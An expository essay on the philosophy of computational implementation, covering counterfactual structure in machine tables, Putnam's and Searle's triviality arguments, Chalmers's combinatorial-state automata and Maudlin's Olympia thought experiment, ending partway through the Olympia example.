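# Counterfactual Structure and the Computation a System Really Carries Out

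## What it means for a physical system to carry out a computation

A computation, as mathematicians define it, is abstract. A program has no weight or location, unlike the computers and brains that people credit with running programs. When a physical system carries out a computation, philosophers say that it implements that computation. It is hard to say when a system does this, in large part because a program specifies what a machine does on every input it might receive, but on any one occasion the machine receives only one input, and most of what the program specifies does not happen.

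Philosophers disagree about whether carrying out a computation depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. On one view, a system computes only if it would also have behaved correctly in those circumstances. On another, only what the system actually does matters, and what it would have done otherwise is a fact about how someone could have used it. The disagreement matters for theories of mind, because many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. It also matters for attempts to find out which procedure a trained neural network follows.

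### A machine with two states

A very small machine is enough to introduce nearly all the ideas. It receives a series of 1s and 0s, and after each one it reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The philosopher Ned Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, used such a machine to explain what a computational state is. His version has a slip in it. He warns that it goes wrong if the first input is a 0, but the table he gives produces the wrong word for every 0: after a single 1, a 0 gets the output "Even". Block's own remedy was to drop the input 0 altogether. Swapping the two outputs for 0 also repairs the machine, and keeps both inputs:

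| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S1 | 0 | "Even" | S1 |
| S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |
| S2 | 0 | "Odd" | S2 |

The machine starts in S1. Its machine table lists what it does next for every internal state and every input. There is nothing more to being in S1 than what the table specifies. Block describes the state as entirely relational: S1 is whatever state outputs "Odd" and moves to S2 when the input is 1, and outputs "Even" and stays in S1 when the input is 0.

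A run is one actual passage through a sequence of states on one input. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 1:

| Step | State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| 2 | S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |
| 3 | S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |

The run uses the two entries for the input 1, one of them twice. It never uses the two entries for the input 0, which make up half the table.

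For larger machines, the unused share can be very large. In this example, there are eight possible series of three inputs, and only one occurs. With twenty inputs, there are more than a million possible series. Tim Maudlin drew attention to this growth in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), observing that a machine may pass through only a few states in a run but still need a vast number of others available, all connected in the right way, to be running the program at all.

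### From physical parts to abstract states

One way to build the machine is with a lever that rests either to the left or to the right, two buttons marked 1 and 0, and two lamps marked "Odd" and "Even". Pressing 1 moves the lever to the other side, then lights "Odd" if the lever is now on the right or "Even" if it is now on the left. Pressing 0 leaves the lever where it is and lights the lamp for that position.

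To call this contraption an implementation of the table is to claim that a certain mapping exists, a function that pairs physical states with abstract ones. Left goes with S1 and right with S2, and the buttons and lamps pair off with the inputs and outputs in the obvious way. David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, stated the condition exactly. Call the mapping *f*, and write an entry of the table as (I, S) → (S′, O), meaning that input I in state S leads to state S′ and output O. The system implements the table if, for every entry,

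- whenever it is in a physical state *s* and receives a physical input *i*, with *f*(*s*) = S and *f*(*i*) = I,
- this causes it to enter a physical state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = S′ and to produce an output *o* with *f*(*o*) = O.

The lever machine passes all four checks. A properly arranged device made of water pipes or transistors would also pass, because the condition does not depend on materials.

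An older, looser standard asks only that the transitions that actually occur match the abstract ones, rather than requiring a match "for every entry". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this "simple mapping account" to Hilary Putnam, who proposed it in the 1960s, and illustrates it with a rock in the morning sun. The rock warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock has stepped through 0, 1, 0, 1, just as a two-state device that flips at every step would. Block raises the same problem with a bucket of water. Someone shouts "one" at the bucket, then pairs its physical configuration at that moment with S1 and the heat it gives off with "Odd". At the next shout, they pair the new configuration with S2 and the heat with "Even", and so on. Afterwards, they can claim that the bucket has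 been tracking odd and even.

Block argues that correlation after the fact is not enough, because "a true realization must satisfy the counterfactuals implicit in the table." There is no reason to think the bucket would have responded correctly if someone had shouted "zero". It takes longer to explain how far this requirement blocks triviality arguments, which aim to show that almost every object carries out almost every computation.

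### Counterfactuals and interventions

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Many counterfactuals are true of the lever machine after its run on 1, 1, 1. For example, if the second input had been a 0, the lever would have stayed on the right and the lamp would have shown "Odd" at that step instead of "Even". The third input, still a 1, would then have made the lamp show "Even". The system's counterfactual structure is the set of true counterfactuals that match the branches of the table not taken in the run.

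Whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it depends on what else one imagines changing. Putnam used this vagueness in ordinary counterfactuals to argue against demanding them for implementation. Chalmers replied that implementation needs only the more definite claim that if the system is in a given state, it will make the transition, however it got there. We can assess this claim without judging which imaginary situation is most similar to the real one. It is nearly the same kind of claim as a law of nature.

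Michael Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, reached much the same requirement from a different starting point. For him, a system implements a model when the model accurately describes it. This requires that if the system *were* to enter state *s* and receive input *i*, it *would* move to the next state that the model assigns. Unlike Chalmers, he does not try to define implementation in more basic terms. His example is a lift with four buttons and four states (door open or closed, on the first or second floor). Even on a day when nobody presses the "up" button, it must be true that if the lift were on the first floor with its door closed and someone pressed the button, the lift would go to the second floor.

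There is considerable agreement that counterfactuals belong in the definition, but less about what makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts that require only the counterfactuals from accounts that also require a causal relation between the states, or a disposition. A disposition is a lasting property that appears only under certain conditions, as a glass's fragility does when the glass is struck. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for the lever machine, but it matters a great deal when someone attaches extra machinery whose only purpose is to make the counterfactuals true.

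An intervention changes one part of a system and leaves the rest to run as usual, to see what depends on that part. After the first 1, the lever is on the right. If someone pushes it back to the left and then presses 1 again, the lamp shows "Odd" instead of "Even", which is good evidence that the lever's position keeps track of the 1s. If the machine also had a pointer on the front that swung left and right in step with the lever, nobody could tell by watching a run whether the lever or the pointer was keeping track. If pushing the pointer by hand changed nothing, we would know it was the lever.

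The rock fails this sort of test. If we return it to temperature T in the evening, it may well not warm to T+1, because the sun caused the earlier warming, not the rock's being at T.

### What a run leaves open

Suppose two lever machines are identical except that the wire behind the 0 button is cut in one of them. An intact 0 wire carries current only while someone presses that button. When both machines run on the input 1, 1, 1, their levers move in the same way, the same lamps light, and no current flows in either 0 wire. Yet by Chalmers's condition only the intact machine implements the table, since the other would do nothing if someone pressed 0. The intact machine's 0 wire is idle machinery because it does nothing during the run but would have acted on a different input.

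Philosophers say that A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The table a machine implements supervenes on how the machine is built, including any cut wires. Maudlin makes the same point about brains, saying that physically identical brains must also be computationally identical. But the table does not supervene on what happens during a single run, because the two lever machines go through identical motions and implement different tables.

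The point about levers matters because of computationalism, the view that having a mind, or a given mental state, consists in carrying out the right computation. If the odd/even table were the right one for having a toothache, anything that satisfied it, whatever its materials, would be *capable* of a toothache. (No one believes this table is the right one; a real candidate would be far larger.) Maudlin adds that a computational theory must also specify when a system exercises this capacity. The natural answer is that the toothache occurs while the system is running the program on the appropriate input.

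If both machines receive the inputs 1, 1, 1, then under this pretence the intact one has a toothache. The one with the cut wire does not implement the table, so the pretence gives no reason to say it has a toothache, even though the same activity occurs in both machines. Maudlin finds this unacceptable because he thinks that what someone experiences at a time depends only on the physical activity at that time. He used this conflict to argue against computational theories of consciousness, though his example was a far more elaborate device than a lever.

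### A system's own procedure

People also want to know how a computing system gets its answers, which counterfactuals about inputs and outputs do not capture. Consider three devices that behave identically on the input 1, 1, 1.

One is the intact lever machine. Another is a recording: it lights "Odd", "Even", "Odd" in that order at the first three button presses, no matter which buttons they are. The last is a table of stored answers. It keeps a record of the buttons pressed so far and looks up that record in a list, on which somebody has written the correct word for each of the fourteen possible series of one, two or three inputs. Their outputs on two different occasions are these:

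| Device | On 1, 1, 1 | On 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lever machine | Odd, Even, Odd | Odd, Odd, Even |
| Recording | Odd, Even, Odd | Odd, Even, Odd |
| Stored answers | Odd, Even, Odd | Odd, Odd, Even |

Changing an input immediately distinguishes the recording from the other two devices, but it does not distinguish the lever machine from the stored answers until the fourth press, when the list runs out. A longer list would delay that difference for as many presses as it covered. Yet the two devices produce their outputs quite differently, since the lever machine flips a lever and the other device looks up an answer that someone worked out beforehand.

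A system's own decision procedure is the process it carries out to produce its outputs, as opposed to one that merely fits or describes them. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* illustrates the contrast with a machine that keeps up an hour's conversation by searching a huge list of conversations prepared in advance. Block concludes that the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He thinks this would not be true of a machine that had working methods for learning and solving problems, even if people had built those methods into it.

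W. V. Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) had already drawn a related distinction between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it. Quine imagined Danish schoolboys learning English from two different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up speaking alike, so both grammars fit all of them, but each grammar guides only the boys who studied it. The rule "count the 1s and divide by two" likewise fits the lever machine's behaviour perfectly, although the machine neither counts nor divides.

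The lever machine is not guided by a rule in Quine's sense either, since he reserved "guided" for someone who knows the rule and can state it. The idea that a system has its own decision procedure falls between fitting a rule and being guided by one. Quine was suspicious of such ideas but did not rule them out. He asked what evidence could favour one rule over another when both permit the same sentences, and he insisted that the difference show up in what the speaker is disposed to do. Interventions on a system's inner parts might provide such evidence, since pushing the lever changes the next output of one device and the other device has no lever.

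Even requiring the right counterfactuals about inner states may not rule out the stored-answer device. The device keeps a record of its inputs. If we pair every record containing an even number of 1s with S1 and every record containing an odd number with S2, each transition comes out right whichever button anyone presses, as long as the list lasts. The device then satisfies the odd/even table. Chalmers found this problem in his own condition, called the result counterintuitive, and responded by requiring more structure inside the states.

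### Three questions and four positions

Debates about counterfactual structure often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Does a system need counterfactual structure to compute? For the lever machine with the cut wire, the question is whether it still tracks odd and even while it runs on 1, 1, 1, or only moves as if it did.

A separate question is whether counterfactual structure can matter to present experience, so that cutting an idle wire could change or remove what a conscious system feels at the time. Someone can think that counterfactual structure matters to what a system computes but not to what it feels. Maudlin does, and for that reason he rejects computationalism.

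Counterfactual structure may not be enough to single out one computation, since the same stored-answer device fits both a procedure that looks things up and one that switches between two states. Someone could be certain that a system needs the right counterfactuals to compute anything, and still be unable to tell from the counterfactuals alone which of several computations it is carrying out.

There are four positions on these questions. The first holds that a system computes only if it would also have followed the untaken branches of the table correctly. The second holds that only what actually happens during a run can matter, so idle machinery makes no difference. The third keeps the counterfactuals but requires the parts active during the run to support them. The fourth holds that counterfactual structure, even if necessary, is compatible with several computations, so something else must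 determine which one the system carries out.

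## The case that computing depends on what a system would have done

The main reason to require counterfactual structure is that if a system only had to pass through the right sequence of states, almost any object would carry out almost any computation. Computationalism would then imply that rocks have minds. Hilary Putnam tried to prove as much in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He concluded that computationalism, which he had done much to launch, could not be the foundation for a theory of mind.

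### Putnam's clock

Putnam's claim, in the words that Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, quotes, is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton." A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, like the one that tracks odd and even. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. Putnam starts with automata that take no input, so that the machine table only says which state follows which. The proof goes like this:

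1. No ordinary object is in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. Putnam's reason is that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every object, and leave it slightly different from moment to moment.
2. Take the period from 12:00 to 12:07 and cut it into seven minutes. Let *s*1 be the set of all the total states the object passes through in the first minute, *s*2 the set for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, no total state belongs to two of these sets.
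3. Choose an automaton and write out seven steps of its run. Putnam chose one that alternates between two states, so its run is A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
4. Define the physical state *a* as "*s*1 or *s*3 or *s*5 or *s*7", and *b* as "*s*2 or *s*4 or *s*6". Pair *a* with A and *b* with B.

The object has now gone through the automaton's run. An ordinary clock makes the trick easy to follow, because we can read the seven sets off its face. The last column of this table applies the same method to a different automaton, which cycles through three states:

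| Minute beginning | Clock | Alternating automaton | Three-state cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | *s*2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | *s*3 | A | C |
| 12:03 | *s*4 | B | A |
| 12:04 | *s*5 | A | B |
| 12:05 | *s*6 | B | C |
| 12:06 | *s*7 | A | A |

Nothing about the clock favours either column. For a longer run, we would only have to cut the time more finely.

Each physical state is a fixed set of physical conditions. The times only help us pick out which conditions go into each set, so Chalmers calls it a misreading to think that the states change their meaning from minute to minute. Putnam also argued that *a* causes *b*, because someone who knew the object's exact state at one moment, the laws of nature, and everything acting on the object from then on could work out that it would be in *b* a minute later.

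John Searle made a similar claim in much less detail in his 1990 address, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, and returned to the subject in *The Rediscovery of Mind* (1992). He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as WordStar. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs.

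### Requiring the untaken transitions

Putnam's mapping gets the actual sequence right, and Chalmers objects to it on two grounds.

One problem is that even the transitions that do occur are unreliable. If a lorry had driven past the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in neither *a* nor *b*, and having been in *a* would not have prevented this. The problem is hard to see in Putnam's argument about causes because he assumes knowledge of everything that acts on the rock during the *next* minute as well. Chalmers thinks this is cheating, because the rock's state in one minute is supposed to lead to its state in the next without help from facts about that next minute.

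Chalmers also argues from transitions that never occur. Suppose the alternating automaton has two more states, and its table adds that C leads to D and D leads to C. A run that starts in A never visits them, so Putnam's mapping pairs them with no physical conditions. We could choose some conditions that the clock was never in and call them C and D, but we would have no reason to expect the first to lead to the second. Chalmers reads "whenever the system is in C, it goes to D" as a claim about what the system would do if it were in C. If it were only a claim about those seven minutes, it would be true simply because the system was never in C.

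Putnam's construction reproduces only a trace, the list of states an automaton goes through on one run. The alternating automaton has the same trace with or without states C and D, and there are endlessly many ways to add further states without changing it. We therefore cannot determine from a matching trace which of these automata the clock implements, if any.

Not everyone accepts that a computing system must be reliable. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer describes a person who works through a rulebook by hand, but tosses a coin before each step and obeys the rule only if it lands heads. Once, every toss lands heads and the person gets the right answer. Schweizer thinks the person has still carried out the procedure, even though no regularity guaranteed it. This is a natural description of that one run, but a less natural answer to the question of which machine table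 the person satisfies. A different rulebook, in which every rule includes "if tails, do nothing", fits the person better and prescribes the same steps when every toss is heads.

The same objections apply to Searle's wall. According to Copeland's *What is computation?* (1996), a device computes when a certain kind of modelling relation holds between the device and a formal specification of an algorithm and its supporting architecture. To exclude nonstandard models like Searle's, Copeland requires the labelling of the device's states to be honest. Nobody may invent the labels afterwards to suit whatever the device happened to do, and the right counterfactuals must be true under those labels. To label the wall, someone would have to work out WordStar's states by some other means and then attach them to whatever the molecules had done, so all of the word processing would happen outside the wall.

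Searle's more basic objection is that nothing is a computer in itself, only in relation to someone who treats it as one. This objection does not depend on walls running every program, which he did not think was a serious problem. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, criticises the terms of Searle's argument but keeps the idea that a device is a digital computer because some person has assigned labels to its internal states. Chalmers can accept a weak version of this, since most systems implement more than one automaton and an observer can choose which one to talk about. But whether the system satisfies the chosen automaton's table is still a matter of fact.

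### A clock with a dial

After blocking Putnam's argument, Chalmers shows how to repair it. The repair needs a clock, which goes through its sequence of states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which has many positions and stays in whichever one it is put. Neither is hard to find, and he suggests that marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

Take the automaton in which A and B lead to each other, and so do C and D. We pair each combination of clock state and dial position with a state of the automaton:

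| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

During the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the system goes through A, B, A, B. If the dial had been at 2, the system *would* have gone through C, D, C, D, as the automaton's table specifies. The clock's reliability ensures the transitions that do occur. An automaton with more separate sequences needs more dial positions. The clock must also never run out of states, or its last state would have no successor. If these conditions are met, every system that contains a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

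So for these automata the counterfactual requirement excludes almost nothing. Chalmers attributes this to the simplicity of the automata. Without inputs, a table can only describe one or a few chains of states that each end in a loop, and a clock with a dial has that much structure. There was therefore no reason to expect such a table to describe a mind. He says a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person does over a lifetime, but it could go only one way, whereas the person would have acted differently if things had gone differently.

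One might object that people who are blind, deaf and paralysed seem to have minds without inputs or outputs. Chalmers replies that we can place the inputs further in, at the optic nerve or the visual cortex. If something stimulated such a person's visual cortex, their internal state would still change.

Once a table has inputs, the clock no longer counts as implementing it. The odd/even table requires different next states for 1 and 0, but the clock moves to the same next state whichever button someone presses.

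### Why counterfactual behaviour is not enough

Putnam agreed that his proof did not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, since we cannot assign those to physical events however we like. He defended a narrower claim instead, that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them. This would still be a problem for computationalists, who usually contrast their view with behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists only in how one behaves and is disposed to behave. If the right behaviour were enough to implement the automaton, the two views would be equivalent.

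Chalmers uses a pair of automata to argue that input-output behavior does not settle which computation a system performs. One outputs 0 at every step, whatever it receives. The other receives a number, exhaustively checks whether it is prime, and outputs 0 at every step of the check and again at the end, whatever the result. The two behave identically on every possible input. Yet the first, a simple device that does nothing but output 0, does not seem to be testing for primes.

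Block had already made this point about intelligence with his stored conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds every conversation on its list that begins with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. The judge's reply narrows the list, the machine types the fourth sentence of one of the remaining conversations, and so on. If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine would also have responded sensibly to anything else the judge might have typed, so it has all the right counterfactuals about what it would say. Block still concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour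 is intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, and that the nature of its internal process is irrelevant. That may be right about intelligence, but it would not help with the prime-tester, since the question there is only which computation the device carries out, and its behaviour gives no evidence of that.

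The requirement must therefore cover internal states as well as inputs and outputs. But mentioning internal states is not enough, because a device that records its inputs and looks up the answers can still pass as an implementation of the odd/even table. Chalmers shows more generally that any system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton with the same input–output behaviour. We sort the possible records by the state the automaton would have reached, as with the odd/even table, and use the dial to supply starting points for any states this leaves out.

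It follows that the device that emits zeros tests for primes if it also keeps a list of its inputs. Similarly, if minds depended on automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike and each carried a video camera and a dial would be mentally alike.

### States with parts

These examples work because a state of an ordinary automaton is a single item with no inner structure, so any set of physical conditions can stand in for it. Chalmers proposes describing minds with combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) instead. A state of a CSA is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with its own range of values. The table gives each component a rule that determines its next value from the current values of all the components and the input.

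Under the revised definition, a physical system implements a CSA if we can divide its internal states into components [*s*¹, *s*², …, *s*ⁿ], each in a distinct physical region, and map the values of each onto the values of the corresponding S, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs, so that every transition in the table meets the same causal condition as before. That is, being in a matching state and receiving a matching input must cause the system to enter the matching next state and produce the matching output.

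A two-bit machine is enough to show the difference this makes. It counts 1s up to three, then starts again from zero, and stores the count in binary as a high bit and a low bit. We can leave out the outputs.

| Current [high, low] | Next, on input 0 | Next, on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 0] |
| [1, 0] | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |
| [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [0, 0] |

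An input of 1 always flips the low bit, and flips the high bit only if the low bit was 1. An input of 0 changes nothing. We could build this with two linked levers, one for each bit. To check it, we would set the levers by hand to each of the four combinations and try both inputs, which makes eight tests. A run on the input 1, 1 involves only two of the eight transitions.

A single wheel has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and advances by one whenever someone presses 1. It implements the ordinary automaton with four states but not the CSA, because the definition requires a distinct region for each bit. We could say that the high bit is 1 when the wheel is at 2 or 3 and that the low bit is 1 when it is at 1 or 3, but both bits would then be facts about the same wheel. Chalmers shows that without some such condition, anything that implemented the ordinary automaton would automatically implement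 the CSA as well, so dividing the state into parts would add no further requirement.

Separate regions also defeat the record-keeping trick, at least in its simple form. Suppose a device has two compartments, each with a strip of paper that gains a mark for every 1. We read the high bit from the left strip, where zero or one mark means 0, two or three marks mean 1, and the values keep alternating in pairs. We read the low bit from the right strip, where an even number of marks means 0 and an odd number means 1. In normal use the strips always have the same number of marks, and the device follows the table.

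But suppose we intervene and put one mark on the left strip and two on the right. That counts as [0, 0], so an input of 1 should lead to [0, 1]. Instead, the left strip ends up with two marks and the right with three, which counts as [1, 1]. The high bit turned on regardless of the low bit because nothing connects the compartments. The two-lever machine avoids this error because its linkage connects the levers. No run of the paper device, on any input, would have revealed this difference, which appears only when we put the parts into combinations that normal use never produces.

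CSAs give Chalmers another way to handle the case of the person cut off from their senses. Even a CSA with no inputs has a demanding structure, because its parts must satisfy so many conditions about what would happen if a given neuron were in a different state.

### Gerrymandered states

An obvious objection is that the definition still allows any physical state, even a long list of unrelated conditions joined by "or", like Putnam's *a*. If states gerrymandered this way could satisfy the requirement for simple automata, more cleverly gerrymandered ones might satisfy it for CSAs.

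Chalmers declines to ban unnatural states, although that is many people's first thought. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support such a ban, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. The ban would also be awkward to apply to ordinary machines, in which many different arrangements of electrons count as the same stored 1. Others have been more hopeful about naturalness. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) tries to define rigorously which automaton a physical system "naturally" implements, emphasizing whether anyone could use the system in practice to perform the computation.

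Chalmers himself replies that a gerrymandered system would have to be impossibly large. To pass every test, each component of a fake would have to be sensitive to the previous state of all the others, which the paper strips were not. The straightforward way to do this is for each component to copy every component's complete record at each step and then add the new input. With two components, the records double in length each time, so after twenty presses they are about a million times as long. Chalmers works out the case of three components, where a hundred steps multiply the length by 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the device soon becomes larger than the known universe. A fake with as many components as a brain would reach that size within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

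This is a good answer to the worry that actual rocks or walls have minds, but a weaker defence of the definition, as Chalmers acknowledges. He thinks the exploding device would not really be carrying out the computation at any size, so the definition includes something it should exclude. He suggests adding a requirement that one uniform mechanism underlie each transition, or that the internal states be causally relevant to what the system does. He does not spell out either suggestion, and the second faces a problem with the prime-tester, whose calculations make no difference to its output.

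The definition may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a variable around in storage depending on where there is room, so the variable has no region of its own. Chalmers thinks a looser independence condition or a two-stage definition could handle this. In the two-stage definition, the computer implements a more complicated CSA that keeps track of the locations, and that CSA has a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one.

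Others doubt that such repairs will ever be enough. Matthias Scheutz, in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), argued that accounts that match physical states with abstract ones cannot overcome Putnam's theorem when they rely on the standard notions of computation, and that implementation needs a different approach. *Computation in Context* (2024) finds no clear winner among the replies to Putnam and Searle. It proposes that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding the system that the context makes salient, and that computation is not trivial once that way is fixed.

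### How much the requirement rules out

Philosophers often treat the counterfactual requirement as inadequate because gerrymandered mappings can still satisfy it. A counting argument for the requirement compares the automata a system can implement as it is with those it could implement if we were free to rewire its causal structure.

If we ignore outputs, a device with four internal states and two inputs has 4⁸, or 65,536, possible transition tables, because each of the eight combinations of state and input can lead to any of the four states. Once the device is built, its transitions are fixed, and we can only choose which physical state to call by which name. There are 24 ways to do this, so the device satisfies at most 24 of the tables, or about one in 2,700. With eight states, the proportion is at most about one in seven billion. Without the counterfactual requirement, we could fit a single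 run to a great many more tables, because the run would not use most of their entries.

This simple version of the count assumes that each abstract state gets exactly one physical state. Systems with far more physical states than the automaton needs, such as devices that keep records, have much more room for regrouping, so the proportion is less impressive for very small automata. But the general version of the argument still leads to the conclusion that, under the requirement, a system can implement at most a vanishingly small fraction of the automata it could implement if rewired. A hypothesis about which computations the brain performs would then be a substantial claim about how the brain works.

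However, a tiny fraction of a huge number can still be large, so this will not satisfy someone who wants an account of implementation to leave each system with only one computation, or close to one. Even a single electronic gate can count as an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on which voltage we call 1. There is now also a triviality theorem for trained neural networks, according to which almost any network matches almost any algorithm if we place no limit on how we translate between them.

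The counterfactual requirement also leaves computation very widespread. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, find the counterfactual account simple and mostly attractive, but note that people usually take it to imply that every deterministic physical system computes some function. This claim is far weaker than Putnam's. The solar system could compute its own laws of motion without also running WordStar, and a computationalist need not believe that computing any function at all is enough for a mind.

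A computationalist does have to accept that a system's computation depends partly on idle machinery, like the wire behind the 0 button. Chalmers regards the counterfactuals as part of computational organisation, so blocking an idle connection changes that organisation. In a footnote, he mentions Maudlin's view that blocking such a connection could not alter or remove a conscious experience. Chalmers does not endorse this view, but says Maudlin's argument needs a thorough treatment of its own. Bishop raises the same difficulty against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*.

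## Maudlin's argument against computational theories of consciousness

Maudlin asked how little physical activity is needed for a machine to run a program, or as he put it, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He answered that hardly any is needed. An arm sliding along a row of water troughs would be enough, as long as a vast amount of motionless machinery stood beside it. His imagined machine raises the same problem for computationalism as the cut wire in the lever machine, but on a much larger scale, since almost all of its parts are idle instead of just one wire.

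Maudlin's argument concerns consciousness in the sense of subjective experience, such as a tickle, a toothache, or what it is like to think about a theorem. These experiences happen at particular times. If Sam has a toothache at 12:05, we naturally look for its basis in what his brain is doing then.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Maudlin states the argument in terms of Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a head that moves along a tape. Each location on the tape holds a 0 or a 1. For each combination of internal state and tape entry, the machine table specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next.

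He says that these three claims are inconsistent:

- The sufficiency condition: for any conscious experience, there is a program, a starting tape and a sequence of machine states S[0] to S[N] such that any machine that has the program and goes through that sequence on that tape has the experience while it does so.
- The necessity condition: a physical system has the experience only if we can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
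- The supervenience thesis: what a system experiences during a period depends entirely on its physical activity during that period, so two systems with exactly the same activity have the same experience, if any.

Maudlin thinks a computationalist has to accept both conditions. Giving up the sufficiency condition would mean giving up computationalism. Without the necessity condition, a system with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, and computation would not be essential to consciousness.

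Maudlin offers evidence for the supervenience thesis, an assumption about the physical basis of experience. Stimulating certain areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at the time of the stimulation, and recordings of brain activity vary with what a person is doing mentally. He mostly needs only a narrow consequence of the thesis, that an inert object placed near a system but not in causal contact with it can neither create nor remove an experience.

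Maudlin gives no weight to the intuition that water troughs are the wrong material for a mind, since he finds it just as mysterious that nerve cells produce toothaches. Critics of computationalism sometimes appeal to this intuition by describing a program running on windmills and old beer cans, expecting the audience to find it absurd that such a thing could be conscious. Maudlin also rejects Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces answers in Chinese by shuffling cards according to rules, because any understanding the shuffling produced could belong to a mind separate from the man's.

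### Building Olympia

Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, which runs the right program for a toothache. He takes his machines' names from E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*, in which a young man falls in love with an automaton called Olympia. Klara can be made of anything, and Maudlin imagines clockwork, possibly as large as the solar system. But the tape must be a row of water troughs, in which full means 1 and empty means 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes by filling or draining it.

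Suppose we know which troughs Klara visits during the toothache, and in what order. We can then build Olympia as follows:

1. Rearrange the troughs in the order of Klara's visits, and give Klara a map of the changes. If Klara visits one trough twice, put another trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and drain together. Klara now moves one trough to the right at each step.
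2. Replace Klara with an armature, an arm that slides along the row from left to right. Wherever Klara would have drained a trough, attach a rod to the drain plug for the arm to hit. Wherever Klara would have filled one, let a hose on the arm run into it. The arm now does to the tape exactly what Klara would have done.
3. Put a float in each trough, with a latch that holds it at the level the water should have reached when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is.
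4. Add copies of Klara, each of them stopped at a different step of the run by a block of wood between its gears. Run a chain from each float to the block in the matching copy. If a float moves, it pulls out the block, the copy starts from that step, and a return chain stops the arm. One more copy starts if the arm reaches the end of the row, and carries on with the rest of the program.

If the steps are numbered from 0 to N, Olympia needs N+1 troughs and N+2 copies of Klara. Olympia counts as in a given machine state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough at which Klara would have been in that state.

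Maudlin rules out some ways of making the machine do even less. Its states have to be physically meaningful, and going from one to the next has to involve physical activity. A rock on a table, for example, does not change state merely because the clock has moved from 12:00 to 12:01.

### A run with three steps

A small program shows how the parts work together. It computes whether two troughs, A and B, hold an odd or even number of 1s. It starts at A, with B immediately to the right, and leaves A full if the number is odd and empty if it is even.

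| State | If the trough is full | If the trough is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go right, enter One | Go right, enter None |
| One | Go left, enter Even | Go left, enter Odd |
| None | Go left, enter Odd | Go left, enter Even |
| Odd | Leave it full, enter Next | Fill it, enter Next |
| Even | Drain it, enter Next | Leave it empty, enter Next |

In the state Next, the machine moves on to another pair of troughs, which we can ignore.

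Suppose A and B are both full. Klara would visit A, then B, then A again, so N is 2. Olympia's row has three troughs, and a pipe joins the last to the first because both are A. There are four copies of Klara, stopped in Start, One, Even and Next. When the arm moves along the row, this happens:

| Step | Trough | State | Water | Float | What the arm does to the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Start | Full | Stays up | Nothing |
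| 1 | B | One | Full | Stays up | Nothing |
| 2 | A again | Even | Full | Stays up | Drains it |

The arm leaves A empty, which is correct, and no copy of Klara has moved. The run has used three of the ten entries in the machine table.

If B is empty, the arm passes A as before. At B, it releases the latch and the float drops, which unblocks the copy held in One and stops the arm. The copy detects that B is empty, enters Odd, goes back to A and leaves it full. This is also correct, since there is now only one 1. Without the copies, the arm would have continued and drained A.

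If A had been empty, the copy waiting in Start would have taken over at once. The copy waiting in Even starts only if someone drains A after the arm first passes it, because otherwise the water there cannot have changed by step 2. The table specifies what to do in Even when the trough is empty, so Olympia needs a way to do it.

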